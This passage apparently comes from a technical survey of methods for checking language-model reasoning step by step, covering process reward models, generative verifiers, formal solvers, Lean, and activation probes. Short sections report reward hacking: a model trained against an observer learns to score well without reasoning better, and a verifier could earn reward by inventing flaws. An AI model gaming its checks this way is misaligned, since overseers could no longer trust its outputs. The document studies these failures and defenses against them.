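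A model trained by reinforcement learning against an observer's scores may learn to write text that scores well without reasoning better, a problem called reward hacking. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B against the supervised observer, training collapsed within 50 iterations, but training against the unsupervised observer finished with no sign of hacking. Both observers eventually failed with a general-purpose model, and the researchers can't fully explain the difference.

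A weakness of the method is that all of its evidence comes from a language model's own judgements. Joint scoring can make these more consistent, but if the model reliably accepts some kind of bad inference, nothing in the training will correct it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

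### Turning step scores into a verdict on the trace

To accept a trace or compare it with another, an observer combines its step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score for the whole trace.

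The choice matters most for long traces:

| Trace | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 150 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 9 steps at 0.98 and one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 steps at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

The product of the step scores ranks the long trace, which has no suspicious step, below the short trace, which has an obviously suspicious one. That would be reasonable if 2% of steps scored 0.98 really were faulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the error rate is constant, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At 2%, the first error would come at step 50 on average, so a trace of 150 steps would almost certainly contain one. But 0.98 may be the observer's default score for any step where it detects no error, in which case the product mostly penalises length.

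The minimum avoids this, but it ignores accumulated doubt. Ten questionable steps get the same 0.60 as one questionable step among nine good ones. In tests of answer selection, Lightman and colleagues found that the product worked best, while Gadetsky and colleagues did marginally better with the last step's score alone. For accepting or rejecting long traces, the minimum seems the safer default unless someone has checked that steps scored 0.98 are wrong about 2% of the time.

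### Generative verifiers

A generative verifier receives the problem, the trace and instructions, and writes an assessment before its verdict. For the invoice step, it might write, "The rule covers invoices above $500. No premise exempts smaller invoices from needing a signature, so the conclusion does not follow." The verdict can be a word, a grade or a number. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives the usual formula for a numerical score, which is the probability the model assigns to "yes" after writing its check, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

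Writing out its reasoning helps a checking model, just as a chain of thought helps a solver, because the model can redo a calculation or try a counterexample. Liu and colleagues report that generative verifiers typically choose answers better than scoring models built from the same base model, but take longer.

The verifier's prompt sets the standard for judging a proof. In the prompt from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a complete and correct proof scores 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe omission scores 0. A solution can't rely on a theorem cited from a paper unless it also proves the theorem. The verifier must explain why each key step, and any that seemed doubtful, is right or wrong.

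That prompt covers a whole solution at once. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) instead checks each step separately, and for each check the verifier is given the problem and all the other steps, including later ones. Later steps can clarify a terse one, but they might also make the verifier more likely to accept a gap, because they show that the argument reaches its intended conclusion.

### Repeated checks and pessimistic verification

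A generative verifier chooses its words partly at random, so repeated checks of the same trace can give different results. The obvious way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose that each check flags a faulty trace 60% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. If three checks are independent, a majority flags 65% of faulty traces and under 1% of correct ones. But often fewer than half of the checks find a given error, and a majority vote is then less likely to detect it than a single check.

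Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a solution if *any* check finds an error. With three independent checks, the chance of catching a faulty trace is

1 − (1 − 0.60)³ ≈ 94%,

and the chance of flagging a correct one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%.

Real checks aren't independent, because the same model with the same prompt tends to overlook the same things. Suppose half of all faulty traces contain an obvious error that each check catches 95% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one that each check catches 25% of the time. A single check still catches 60% on average, but three checks together catch only 79%. A model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error can miss it no matter how many times it checks. False alarms cluster too, for instance on correct proofs with terse steps, so their rate also rises more slowly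 than the formula predicts. Checks by different models may make fewer of the same mistakes.

Huang and colleagues vary how much of the proof each check focuses on. In their progressive version, the verifier first examines the whole proof. If it finds no error, it examines each half closely, then each quarter, and so on, stopping after any round that finds an error. With n rounds, there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. This catches obvious errors early and reserves the more detailed checks for proofs that pass the earlier rounds.

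On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, a single check by GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of faulty solutions (calculated from its reported Balanced F1) and wrongly rejected 8% of correct ones. Three progressive rounds, which checked the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters, caught 82% and wrongly rejected 15%, using up to seven checks. If checks erred independently, just three at the original rates would have caught 96% and wrongly rejected 23%. The comparison is rough because checking part of a solution is a different task from checking all of it, but it suggests that the checks miss many of the same faulty solutions.

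Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 from GPT-5 by hand and judged that 9 identified critical errors that the original graders had missed, 9 concerned minor flaws and 2 were baseless. For the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The reviewers were assessing their own method, so their judgments call for some caution, but the difference between the models is large. Pessimistic verification depends on a verifier whose objections usually have some basis, because with a weak verifier it mostly collects bad objections.

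### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

A verifier trained only to give the right grade can learn to object for bad reasons. Shao and colleagues ran into this with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that both writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts grade a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning. If the expert's grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

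1 − |s′ − s|,

provided the output had the required format. A verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and then inventing the flaw.

The researchers' remedy was a second observer, a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the errors it names exist and justify the grade. They trained the meta-verifier on analyses rated by experts, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed equally accurate. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier had been trained to score well with the same meta-verifier.

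As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports an error, several times over, and a majority of its reviews decides whether the objection stands.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade. If no objection survives, it gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown out.

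In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. It works because confirming a stated error is easier than finding one. However, if a proof contains an error that none of the analyses mentions, the procedure still gives it a 1, and the proof becomes training data for the next verifier with that score.

The researchers also found that a model prompted to write and assess a proof in one go tended to rate the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to give 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to the accuracy of the self-assessment.

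For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. This is pessimistic verification on a large scale. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 5% of checks, a correct proof would pass all 64 less than 4% of the time, but the system can make many attempts. Experts judged that the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results measure the writing and the checking together, so they are good evidence that such a verifier can guide a search to sound proofs, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an arbitrary proof from elsewhere.

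### How to cut a trace into steps

Developers usually split reasoning into steps at line breaks, but models differ a good deal in where they put them. Lightman and colleagues trained their solver to write one step per line, but only someone who controls the solver can do this. Other developers have to correct the splits afterwards. *Right Is Not Enough* joins any step shorter than 12 tokens to the next one. Liu and colleagues describe methods that merge neighbouring steps, choose where to split according to a model's confidence, or score every token instead of every step. Laboratory protocols are easier to split, because each step in *BioPRM* is a record with an action, its objects and its parameters.

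Splitting the reasoning too finely produces fragments such as "Now consider the second case", which contain no claim and so can't be valid or invalid. Steps that are too long contain several inferences but get only one score. An observer may then overlook a small error, and even if it flags the step, someone still has to find the faulty line.

Splitting a trace into steps can also separate a claim from its reason. Suppose one line of a trace is "n must be even" and the next is "If n were odd, n² would be odd, but n² = 2m²." An observer that has seen only the steps up to the first line will find it unsupported and raise a false alarm. Letting the observer read later steps, as *Right Is Not Enough* does, avoids this.

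Corrections are harder to handle. Suppose a model writes "112 pens" and two lines later writes "wait, 6 × 17 is 102". An observer that rejects any trace with a faulty step will reject this one, although the final argument is sound. If both lines fall within one step, the same observer may accept the trace. Strict checking therefore suits a finished proof better than a raw chain of thought, where false starts are normal.

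Dividing a trace into more steps can lower its score even when the trace contains no errors. If an observer model gives every step a score of 0.98 and multiplies the scores, an argument divided into four steps gets 0.92, and the same argument divided into fifteen gets 0.74. With a threshold of 0.8, only the four-step version would pass.

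## How much reasoning can be translated into logic and checked by a program?

Process reward models and generative verifiers both use a language model to assess each step. A solver instead computes whether a logical formula follows from others, but it accepts only formulas as input. Most traces are in ordinary language, so a model has to translate them first, which researchers call autoformalisation. Solvers rarely make mistakes, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the translation and from premises missing from the trace.

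### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, built an observer of this kind for questions outside mathematics and programming. It writes each step in first-order logic, a formal language with names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "and" and "not", and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Let Fᵢ be the formula for step i and K the set of formulas accepted so far. K starts out empty, and VeriCoT handles each step as follows:

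1. *Translate.* A model writes the step as Fᵢ, reusing the predicates from earlier steps. If it needs a new predicate, it defines one and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. *Test for contradiction.* If K implies ¬Fᵢ, VeriCoT marks the step a "contradiction".
3. *Test for entailment.* If K implies Fᵢ, the step passes and Fᵢ joins K.
4. *Look for a premise.* If K implies neither, a model proposes premises from the question, the supplied documents or common sense, and translates those too. VeriCoT drops any that contradict K and joins the rest into one formula P. If K and P together imply Fᵢ, the step passes, and P and Fᵢ join K. Otherwise VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".
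5. *Judge the premise (optional).* A model reads each new premise in words. If the premise came from a document, the model decides whether the document supports it. If it came from common sense, the model decides whether it is acceptable in context.

A trace passes only if all its steps pass. The Z3 solver tests whether K implies F by searching for a way to make K true and F false. If there is none, K implies F.

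### The invoice example in VeriCoT

In the invoice example, the company's rule, the fact about the invoice a, and the system's step become

- ∀x (amount(x) > 500 → signature(x))
- amount(a) = 450
- amount(a) < 500 ∧ ¬signature(a)

K is empty when VeriCoT reaches the step, so the solver finds neither a contradiction nor an entailment. The model then takes the rule and the amount from the problem as premises. They imply that the amount is below 500, but the solver finds them consistent with signature(a) being true, so the step still fails.

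It passes if the model adds

∀x (signature(x) → amount(x) > 500),

which means that only invoices above $500 need a signature. If this invoice needed one, its amount would have to exceed 500, and it is 450. The new premise doesn't contradict the company's rule, so VeriCoT keeps it.

The verdict now depends on whether someone accepts that premise. If the model attributed it to the problem, the judge should object that the problem doesn't contain it. If the model called it common sense, the judge only has to find it acceptable, and many people in an office would. The solver can't decide whether the premise is acceptable, but VeriCoT has at least made a hidden assumption explicit, so a person can accept or reject it.

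Searching only for supporting premises can, however, miss contradictions. Suppose the company's handbook also requires a signature on every invoice from a new supplier, and this invoice comes from one. K contains only what VeriCoT has added to it, so the solver can't find the contradiction unless the model extracts both the rule and the fact that the supplier is new.

### How many traces pass?

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small artificial collections of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and LegalBench-SARA has questions about tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

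| Test set | Traces that passed | Right answers among traces that passed | Right answers among all traces | Right answers among traces that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

A pass is good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter but very weak evidence on BioASQ, where traces that pass are only about four percentage points more likely to have the right answer than traces that fail. The figures also measure right answers rather than valid steps, so they don't show how many passing traces contained a bad inference.

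A failed check doesn't show that the reasoning is bad. In VeriCoT's worked example, a trace goes from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The solver accepts this step only after a model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. If the model had omitted or mistranslated that premise, VeriCoT would have marked a sound step as ungrounded. A step can also fail because the part of logic that VeriCoT supports can't express it.

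Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Feng and colleagues think this shows that models assume too much. That is plausible, but a step would also be counted as ungrounded if the search failed to find its premises.

When the researchers switched off premise generation, the share of traces that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on LegalBench-SARA, so nearly every pass depends on model-supplied premises. The judge rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the test set, and 87% to 96% of the premises from the context properly supported. These rates are decent for single premises, but if a trace needs five, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all five are acceptable is 59%. It also seems that a trace could count as passing in the table even if the judge would have rejected a premise,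 because the paper treats the judge's approval as a separate condition when selecting training data.

The researchers then gave the model VeriCoT's objections and let it rewrite its reasoning. Without the judge's comments, the share of traces that passed rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Overall accuracy changed by less than two points on each test set, and it fell on ProofWriter. The rewriting mostly made the arguments easier to formalise, which is useful to readers who want arguments a program can check, but it did little to correct wrong answers.

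### Theorem proving with MATP

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATP (multi-step automatic theorem proving). GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and proposed conclusion into logic together, which makes it more likely that the same word becomes the same predicate throughout. The theorem prover Vampire then tries to derive each step S and its negation ¬S from the problem's premises. MATP labels the step "true" if Vampire can derive S, "false" if it can derive ¬S, and "unknown" if it can derive neither.

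Unlike VeriCoT, MATP doesn't use the earlier steps as premises at this stage. It tests whether a statement follows from the problem's premises, not whether the system's inference was valid. As a result, it usually marks a step as unknown or false when the step follows correctly from an earlier mistake, and it marks an unjustified step as true if the statement happens to follow from the premises.

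A second test partly makes up for this. MATP collects the true steps that add something new and checks whether they are enough to settle the conclusion without the original premises. This catches traces whose answer is right by accident. For example, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big. It derived that *Anne* is big and then gave the right answer. Every step was true, but none supported the answer.

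The researchers labelled the steps of 600 traces by hand and compared MATP with two language models prompted to judge the same steps. The scores are macro F1, the standard F1 score averaged over the three labels.

| Test set | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD (artificial categories) | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| FOLIO (sentences written by people) | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 |

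Some of the gap arises because the judges often confused "false" with "unknown", which lowers their scores even though an observer that only accepts or rejects steps would reject both. The judges also marked many correct steps as false or unknown when the inference was implicit or took several moves, and those errors would be false alarms for any observer. Both judges are now old models.

A bigger problem is that MATP uses the known answer to check its translations. If Vampire's verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the answer key, MATP redoes the translation, up to three attempts in all. All three attempts failed in about 1% of cases on the two artificial test sets and 31.9% on FOLIO. The FOLIO failures include about 4% of cases where Vampire could never run the formulas and 28% where the formulas ran but the verdict disagreed with the answer key, in a few cases because the key itself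 was wrong. An observer in ordinary use has no answer key, so it could not tell those 28% from the successes.

Most of the translation errors are mundane. GPT-4o translated "either a plant or an animal" with an "or" that allows both. It translated "referee observer" as different predicates in two sentences, so the prover could not connect them. In another trace, the step "A pet dog is a type of pet" became "every dog is a pet", which doesn't follow from the premises, so MATP flagged the step even though nobody would dispute the original wording.

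MATP also deletes sentences with expressions such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before translation. This keeps the formulas simple, but it means the prover does not check the hedged parts of the reasoning.

### Step checking in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every inference in a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

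In one system, Safe (2025), a language model restates each step of a mathematical solution as a Lean theorem, and Lean's kernel checks a proof of it. In *Grading the Graders*, a survey of such checkers, Yin (2026) notes that the kernel guarantees valid proofs, but no part of the system checks that the model's theorems match the original steps. Safe can report that it failed to formalise a step, which is better than guessing.

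Lean can be used for ordinary logic puzzles too. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. The model writes three lines of reasoning for each question, one for each possible answer. The line for "true" comes with a Lean proof of the proposition P, and the line for "false" with a proof of ¬P. During training, the model earns part of its reward for proofs that Lean accepts. That part applies only to the text of the line the proof belongs to, so one bad proof doesn't count against the other line. At test time, the model can read Lean's error messages and try to repair a failed proof up to three times.

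The third line has no proof. Showing that P is unknown would require showing that no proof of P or of ¬P exists, and a failed attempt doesn't show that. If the model finds no valid proof within its attempts, VeriLogic uses the model's own prediction. The average gains over the strongest comparable methods were 6.4% for Qwen3-4B, 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8% for Qwen3-8B. These results support using Lean as a source of feedback for training. They are weaker evidence about whether the prose next to a proof is valid, because the kernel checks only the proof.

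### Reasoning about code and time

Translation gets easier when the subject has a small fixed vocabulary. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a Gemini model explain bugs in which a program uses a variable before it has been given a value. An explanation of this kind is correct if two implications hold:

- the code implies the model's claims about it, and
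- those claims imply that the bug exists.

For these bugs, checking the second implication means finding a place where a variable has no value, a path its contents travel along, and a place where the program uses them. A model extracts these facts from the explanation, for example that "data_" has no value at line 375 of one file and that its contents reach line 2538 of another. A program in Datalog, a simple logic language, then checks whether the facts fit together.

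The researchers collected 100 explanations of 20 bugs at Google and judged 88 of them valid. The Datalog check confirmed 18 of the 88. Most of the others failed because the model did not extract facts that were plainly in the explanation. When the researchers ran the extraction five times and pooled the facts, the check confirmed 36 explanations, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

The check confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, and Sistla and colleagues describe its precision as perfect. But with only 12 cases, even if they were independent, a check that misses about 20% of errors could still have missed none. More importantly, the researchers left checking the first implication to future work, so a made-up fact about the code could pass if it fitted the others. In their example, a model declared two pieces of code equivalent because it assumed from the names that the functions they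 called, "has_value" and "IsEmpty", were opposites. In a separate test with 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent, the formal check caught six of the model's eight wrong judgements.

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids translating problems about time into logic by starting from the formal version. Its system, TRACE, generates a consistent network of events and then writes it out in English. TRACE uses Allen's interval algebra, which has 13 possible relations between two stretches of time, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps", and determines which relations can follow from others.

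Suppose a meeting starts before lunch and ends during it, and lunch starts before a phone call and ends during the call. The meeting must then start before the call starts and end before the call ends. It may end before the call begins, just as the call begins, or during the call. A solver can therefore prove that a step concluding "so the meeting ended before the call began" is invalid.

The researchers gave eight models 1,200 of these problems, required them to write their reasoning in a set format, and had a solver check each step. They report a "spurious guessing" rate of about 28% for mid-sized models, meaning these models often gave the right answer after invalid steps. However, the method requires problems already stated in formal terms, so a user's question about a real schedule would still need to be translated first.

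### Checking equations while the model writes

Some parts of a trace, such as equations, are already formal. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) presents a way to check equations as a model writes them, without a second model. A simple pattern-matching program picks out each finished equation, and a computer algebra system evaluates both sides. If the equation contains variables, the system substitutes sample values and compares the results. The check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the model continues writing on its own hardware.

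If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note that the line is wrong, with the mismatched values. The model then continues and has to find the correction itself. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote 6% to 7% more text. The improvement came from answers in which the check had found a fault, and accuracy hardly changed for the rest.

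The check flagged over half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of the model's answers were wrong without intervention. So in at least 15% of cases, it flagged an answer that would have been right anyway, either because the model would have corrected its own error or because the flag was mistaken. A mistaken flag does limited harm here because the model only rechecks the line, but an observer that rejected every flagged trace would discard many correct answers.

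The method covers little of what can go wrong. It would catch "6 × 17 = 112", but not "six boxes of 17 pens hold 112 pens", which contains the same mistake in words. It skips equations with a single symbol on one side, since these are usually definitions. It also evaluates each equation independently of the problem, so it can't check whether the equation is the right one for that problem.

### Errors of plan

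That last gap can be large. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, examined the answers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat to 1,319 grade-school problems and found that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote

16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82.

All four equations are true, but the correct answer is $18. The model multiplied the eggs by the number she ate, which it had no reason to do, and calculated correctly after that.

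Hegde trained a detector on warning signs within the trace, such as false equations, unused numbers from the question and unexplained values. It flagged 18.3% of correct traces but only 12% of those with a wrong plan and correct arithmetic, so between these two groups, a flag was weak evidence that the trace was right.

The 67.1% comes from one weak 2023 model, and a current model would fail on different problems and perhaps in different ways. But checking arithmetic cannot find an error in the choice of what to calculate, whichever model makes it.

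Translating reasoning into logic can expose a step whose arithmetic is correct but doesn't fit the problem, if the formulas record what each number stands for. Although "16 × 3 = 48" is true, a solver would reject "the number of eggs left after breakfast is 16 × 3" because it doesn't follow from the problem. If the reasoning gives only the arithmetic, the translator has to infer what the numbers stand for, and it may get this wrong.

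Hegde tried another approach, treating the trace as a small program. If the price of an egg changes from $2 to $5, the steps above give $205. The model answered the changed question with $450, so the steps did not describe a procedure that it followed consistently. Where the test could be run, it rejected 81.4% of traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also rejected 45.5% of correct traces. This false alarm rate is too high to use the test alone, at least with a model this inconsistent.

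### What does a correct proof leave unchecked?

A solver or the Lean kernel proves that one formula follows from others, but someone still has to make sure that the formulas mean the same thing as the original words. VeriCoT, for example, can prove that the translated steps follow from the premises it found, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

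Yin generalises the point by grading observers on the source of the standard they apply:

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | Independent truth, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A formal system that can decide one property | No case is missing for that property |
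| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No case is missing within the domain |
| L5 | A checker for every property | Impossible |

Parts of the same system can be at different levels. Yin puts Safe's kernel at L4 and its theorem statements at L0. By the same reasoning, VeriCoT's solver would rank high, while the translations and premises it receives from a model would be at L0.

The step from L2 to L3 concerns missing cases. Yin's own system once proposed only 2 as the answer to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. A checker substituted 2 into the condition, found that it held, and passed the answer. Substitution tests only the proposed solutions, so it could not have revealed the missing 0. Lean would also miss it if the theorem were only that 2 is a solution. Lean could expose the omission if the formal statement were that the set of solutions is exactly {2}, which is false. So whoever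 writes the formal statement determines whether the checker can detect a missing case.

Yin also argues that L3 and L4 can't be achieved for open questions about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, because no formal system contains all the relevant facts. A program can check whether a diagnosis follows from a clinical rule and a set of test results, but not whether the rule covers the patient or whether another disease has been overlooked.

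A language model can do worse with a sound checker than without one. Yin's checker for mathematics passed all 42 of its own tests. When a language model split each problem into parts for the checker, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the same model without the checker got all 20 right each time. Much of the drop came from the model splitting problems badly, so that the checker correctly verified the wrong thing.

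The levels are more useful for describing checkers than for measuring them. Yin, the sole author, assessed 11 of the 17 surveyed papers from their abstracts. When language models applied the scheme, they mostly agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.84) but much less with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). No other person has tried it. The levels also don't measure accuracy, so an L2 checker may be right more often than an L3 one.

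Even with these gaps, a formal proof saves a reader a lot of work. A mathematician who has a Lean proof of a result can skip the argument and check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the claim in words. Without a formal proof, somebody has to read every step or trust a language model to do it.

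## Can an observer detect bad steps from a model's internal activations?

Process reward models, generative verifiers and solvers all work from the text of a trace. As a model writes that text, it computes activations, the numbers at each layer that it uses to produce the next token. Anyone who runs the model can record these activations and use them to judge each step. Small observers built this way have sometimes matched process reward models hundreds of times their size at finding faulty steps, but their results vary a lot with the model and the task.

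### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers have the model write many traces, record its activations at each step, and label each step as correct or faulty. They then train the classifier to predict the labels and leave the model itself unchanged. In the simplest version, h is the list of activations for a step and the probe computes

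p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that the step is faulty. Training adjusts only the constant b and the weights w, one for each activation.

A probe scores a reasoning step from the hidden states of the model that wrote it, whereas a process reward model scores the step from hidden states it computes itself by reading the finished text. The probe therefore needs no second language model at run time, and it might detect information the text leaves out, for instance that the model nearly wrote a different number.

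In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a larger probe with just under 10 million parameters. For each token in a step, the probe compresses the hidden states from all layers to 512 numbers. One transformer layer then combines information across the tokens. The probe averages the results across the tokens, and a two-layer network turns the average into a score for the step. Another version uses attention weights and the model's next-token probabilities instead of hidden states.

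To train the probe, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write three solutions to each of about 10,800 mathematics problems from PRM800K. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B then labelled the steps. The labelling model saw the correct answer, so the method needs problems with reference solutions even when a model labels its own steps. The researchers prompted the labelling model to report errors that would prevent the solver from reaching the correct solution. Given that instruction, it might well mark "The invoice is below $500, so it needs no signature" as correct if no signature is in fact needed. A probe trained on such labels learns something between whether a step is valid and whether it helps reach the answer.

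### ReProbe and process reward models

Ni and colleagues measured how well each observer ranks faulty steps above correct ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that get flagged. A perfect observer scores 100, and one that ranks steps at random scores roughly the percentage of steps that are faulty. The table compares the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest average score of the eight process reward models tested.

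| Test set | Random scores | Process reward model (7 billion parameters) | Probe (under 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17.3 | 53.1 | 55.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 6.1 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| Undergraduate proofs | 15.3 | 31.0 | 26.4 |
| Trip planning | 52.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
| Meeting planning | 58.8 | 75.7 | 81.9 |
| Calendar scheduling | 48.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| General-knowledge questions | 11.6 | 33.4 | 38.1 |
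| School science questions | 12.5 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

The probe did slightly worse than the other observer on mathematics overall but better on everything else, even though it was trained only on mathematics. Both observers did poorly on proofs, where validity matters most. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the labels for this test too. It agreed with human labels on 95% of PRM800K steps but only 87% of steps in the undergraduate proofs, so some of the observers' apparent mistakes on those proofs may be labeling errors.

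These traces were short, with each step on its own line. The researchers also tested models in their "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons freely before answering, and treated each sentence as a step. This free reasoning is closer to what current models write. For Qwen3-32B, the probe averaged 63.1 on mathematics, against 74.8 for the same process reward model. On grade-school problems the gap was wider, at 53.5 against 93.0. Outside mathematics, the probe was slightly ahead, at 55.8 against 53.2. This probe had trained on a third as many traces, which may explain part of the gap in mathematics.

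With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, the probe picked a correct answer out of ten 60.6% of the time on average. Picking the answer the model had given the highest probability did equally well, and the best process reward model reached 63.0%.

The probe's signal seems to build up towards the end of a step. Ni and colleagues replaced the activations with an average, one token at a time, and measured how much the probe's score changed. The last token mattered most in about 40% of steps, and a full stop mattered most in about 27%. "Wait", which models often use to begin a correction, mattered most in about 2.5%.

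On competition mathematics, a process reward model scored 58.6, a probe that used attention weights scored 52.9, and a simple weighted combination of the two scored 61.3, so the two observers don't make all the same mistakes. But combining two noisy observers of the same text can also raise the score, so the gain is only weak evidence that activations contain information the text lacks.

The pair can also save work if the process reward model checks only the steps that the probe flags as doubtful. On competition mathematics, this eliminated 56% of the process reward model's checks without lowering the score. The same threshold for flagging steps would have lowered the score on proofs from 30.1 to 23.4, so it has to be set separately for each kind of problem.

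### Can a probe guide a model to better answers?

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used both kinds of observer to steer the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as it wrote. Fadeeva had also worked on ReProbe, so this is not an independent replication. Their method samples a possible next step and accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α,

where V is the observer's estimate that the step is correct, Q is a companion model's estimate that the trace will end in the right answer, and α sets how strict the test is. With V = 0.95 and Q = 0.9, the model keeps the step 86% of the time if α = 1 and 21% of the time if α = 10. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five traces this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

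The table gives average accuracy on five test sets covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles. Accuracy without an observer should be the same in both columns, but the accuracy of single answers differs by almost six points, so the two sets of runs are not strictly comparable.

| Method | Runs with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model | Runs with ReProbe |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no observer | 47.9% | 42.1% |
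| Majority vote of 25, no observer | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Vote of 25 weighted by the observer's scores | 59.4% | 55.0% |
| Steps guided by the observer, α = 10 | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Estimated computation for guided steps (trillions of operations per problem) | 290 | 35 |

Guidance from the process reward model clearly outperformed the plain vote. In this experiment, guidance from the probe mainly reduced the number of tokens needed for a result similar to the plain vote's. At the best setting, α = 20, it reached 56.2%, slightly above the plain vote, and the model wrote 27% fewer tokens.

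The results on common-sense questions differ most from those of Ni and colleagues, whose probe transferred better beyond mathematics with Qwen3-8B. At α = 10, guidance from the process reward model raised accuracy from 46.6% for the plain vote to 54.5%, but guidance from the probe lowered it from 47.8% to 41.7%. The activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics may be less useful on such questions. This probe also used only the last layer, whereas the original used all of them. The experiment measures final answers, so it doesn't show directly which observer found more faulty steps.

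### Circuit-based checking

A probe's score doesn't show what went wrong in the computation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.

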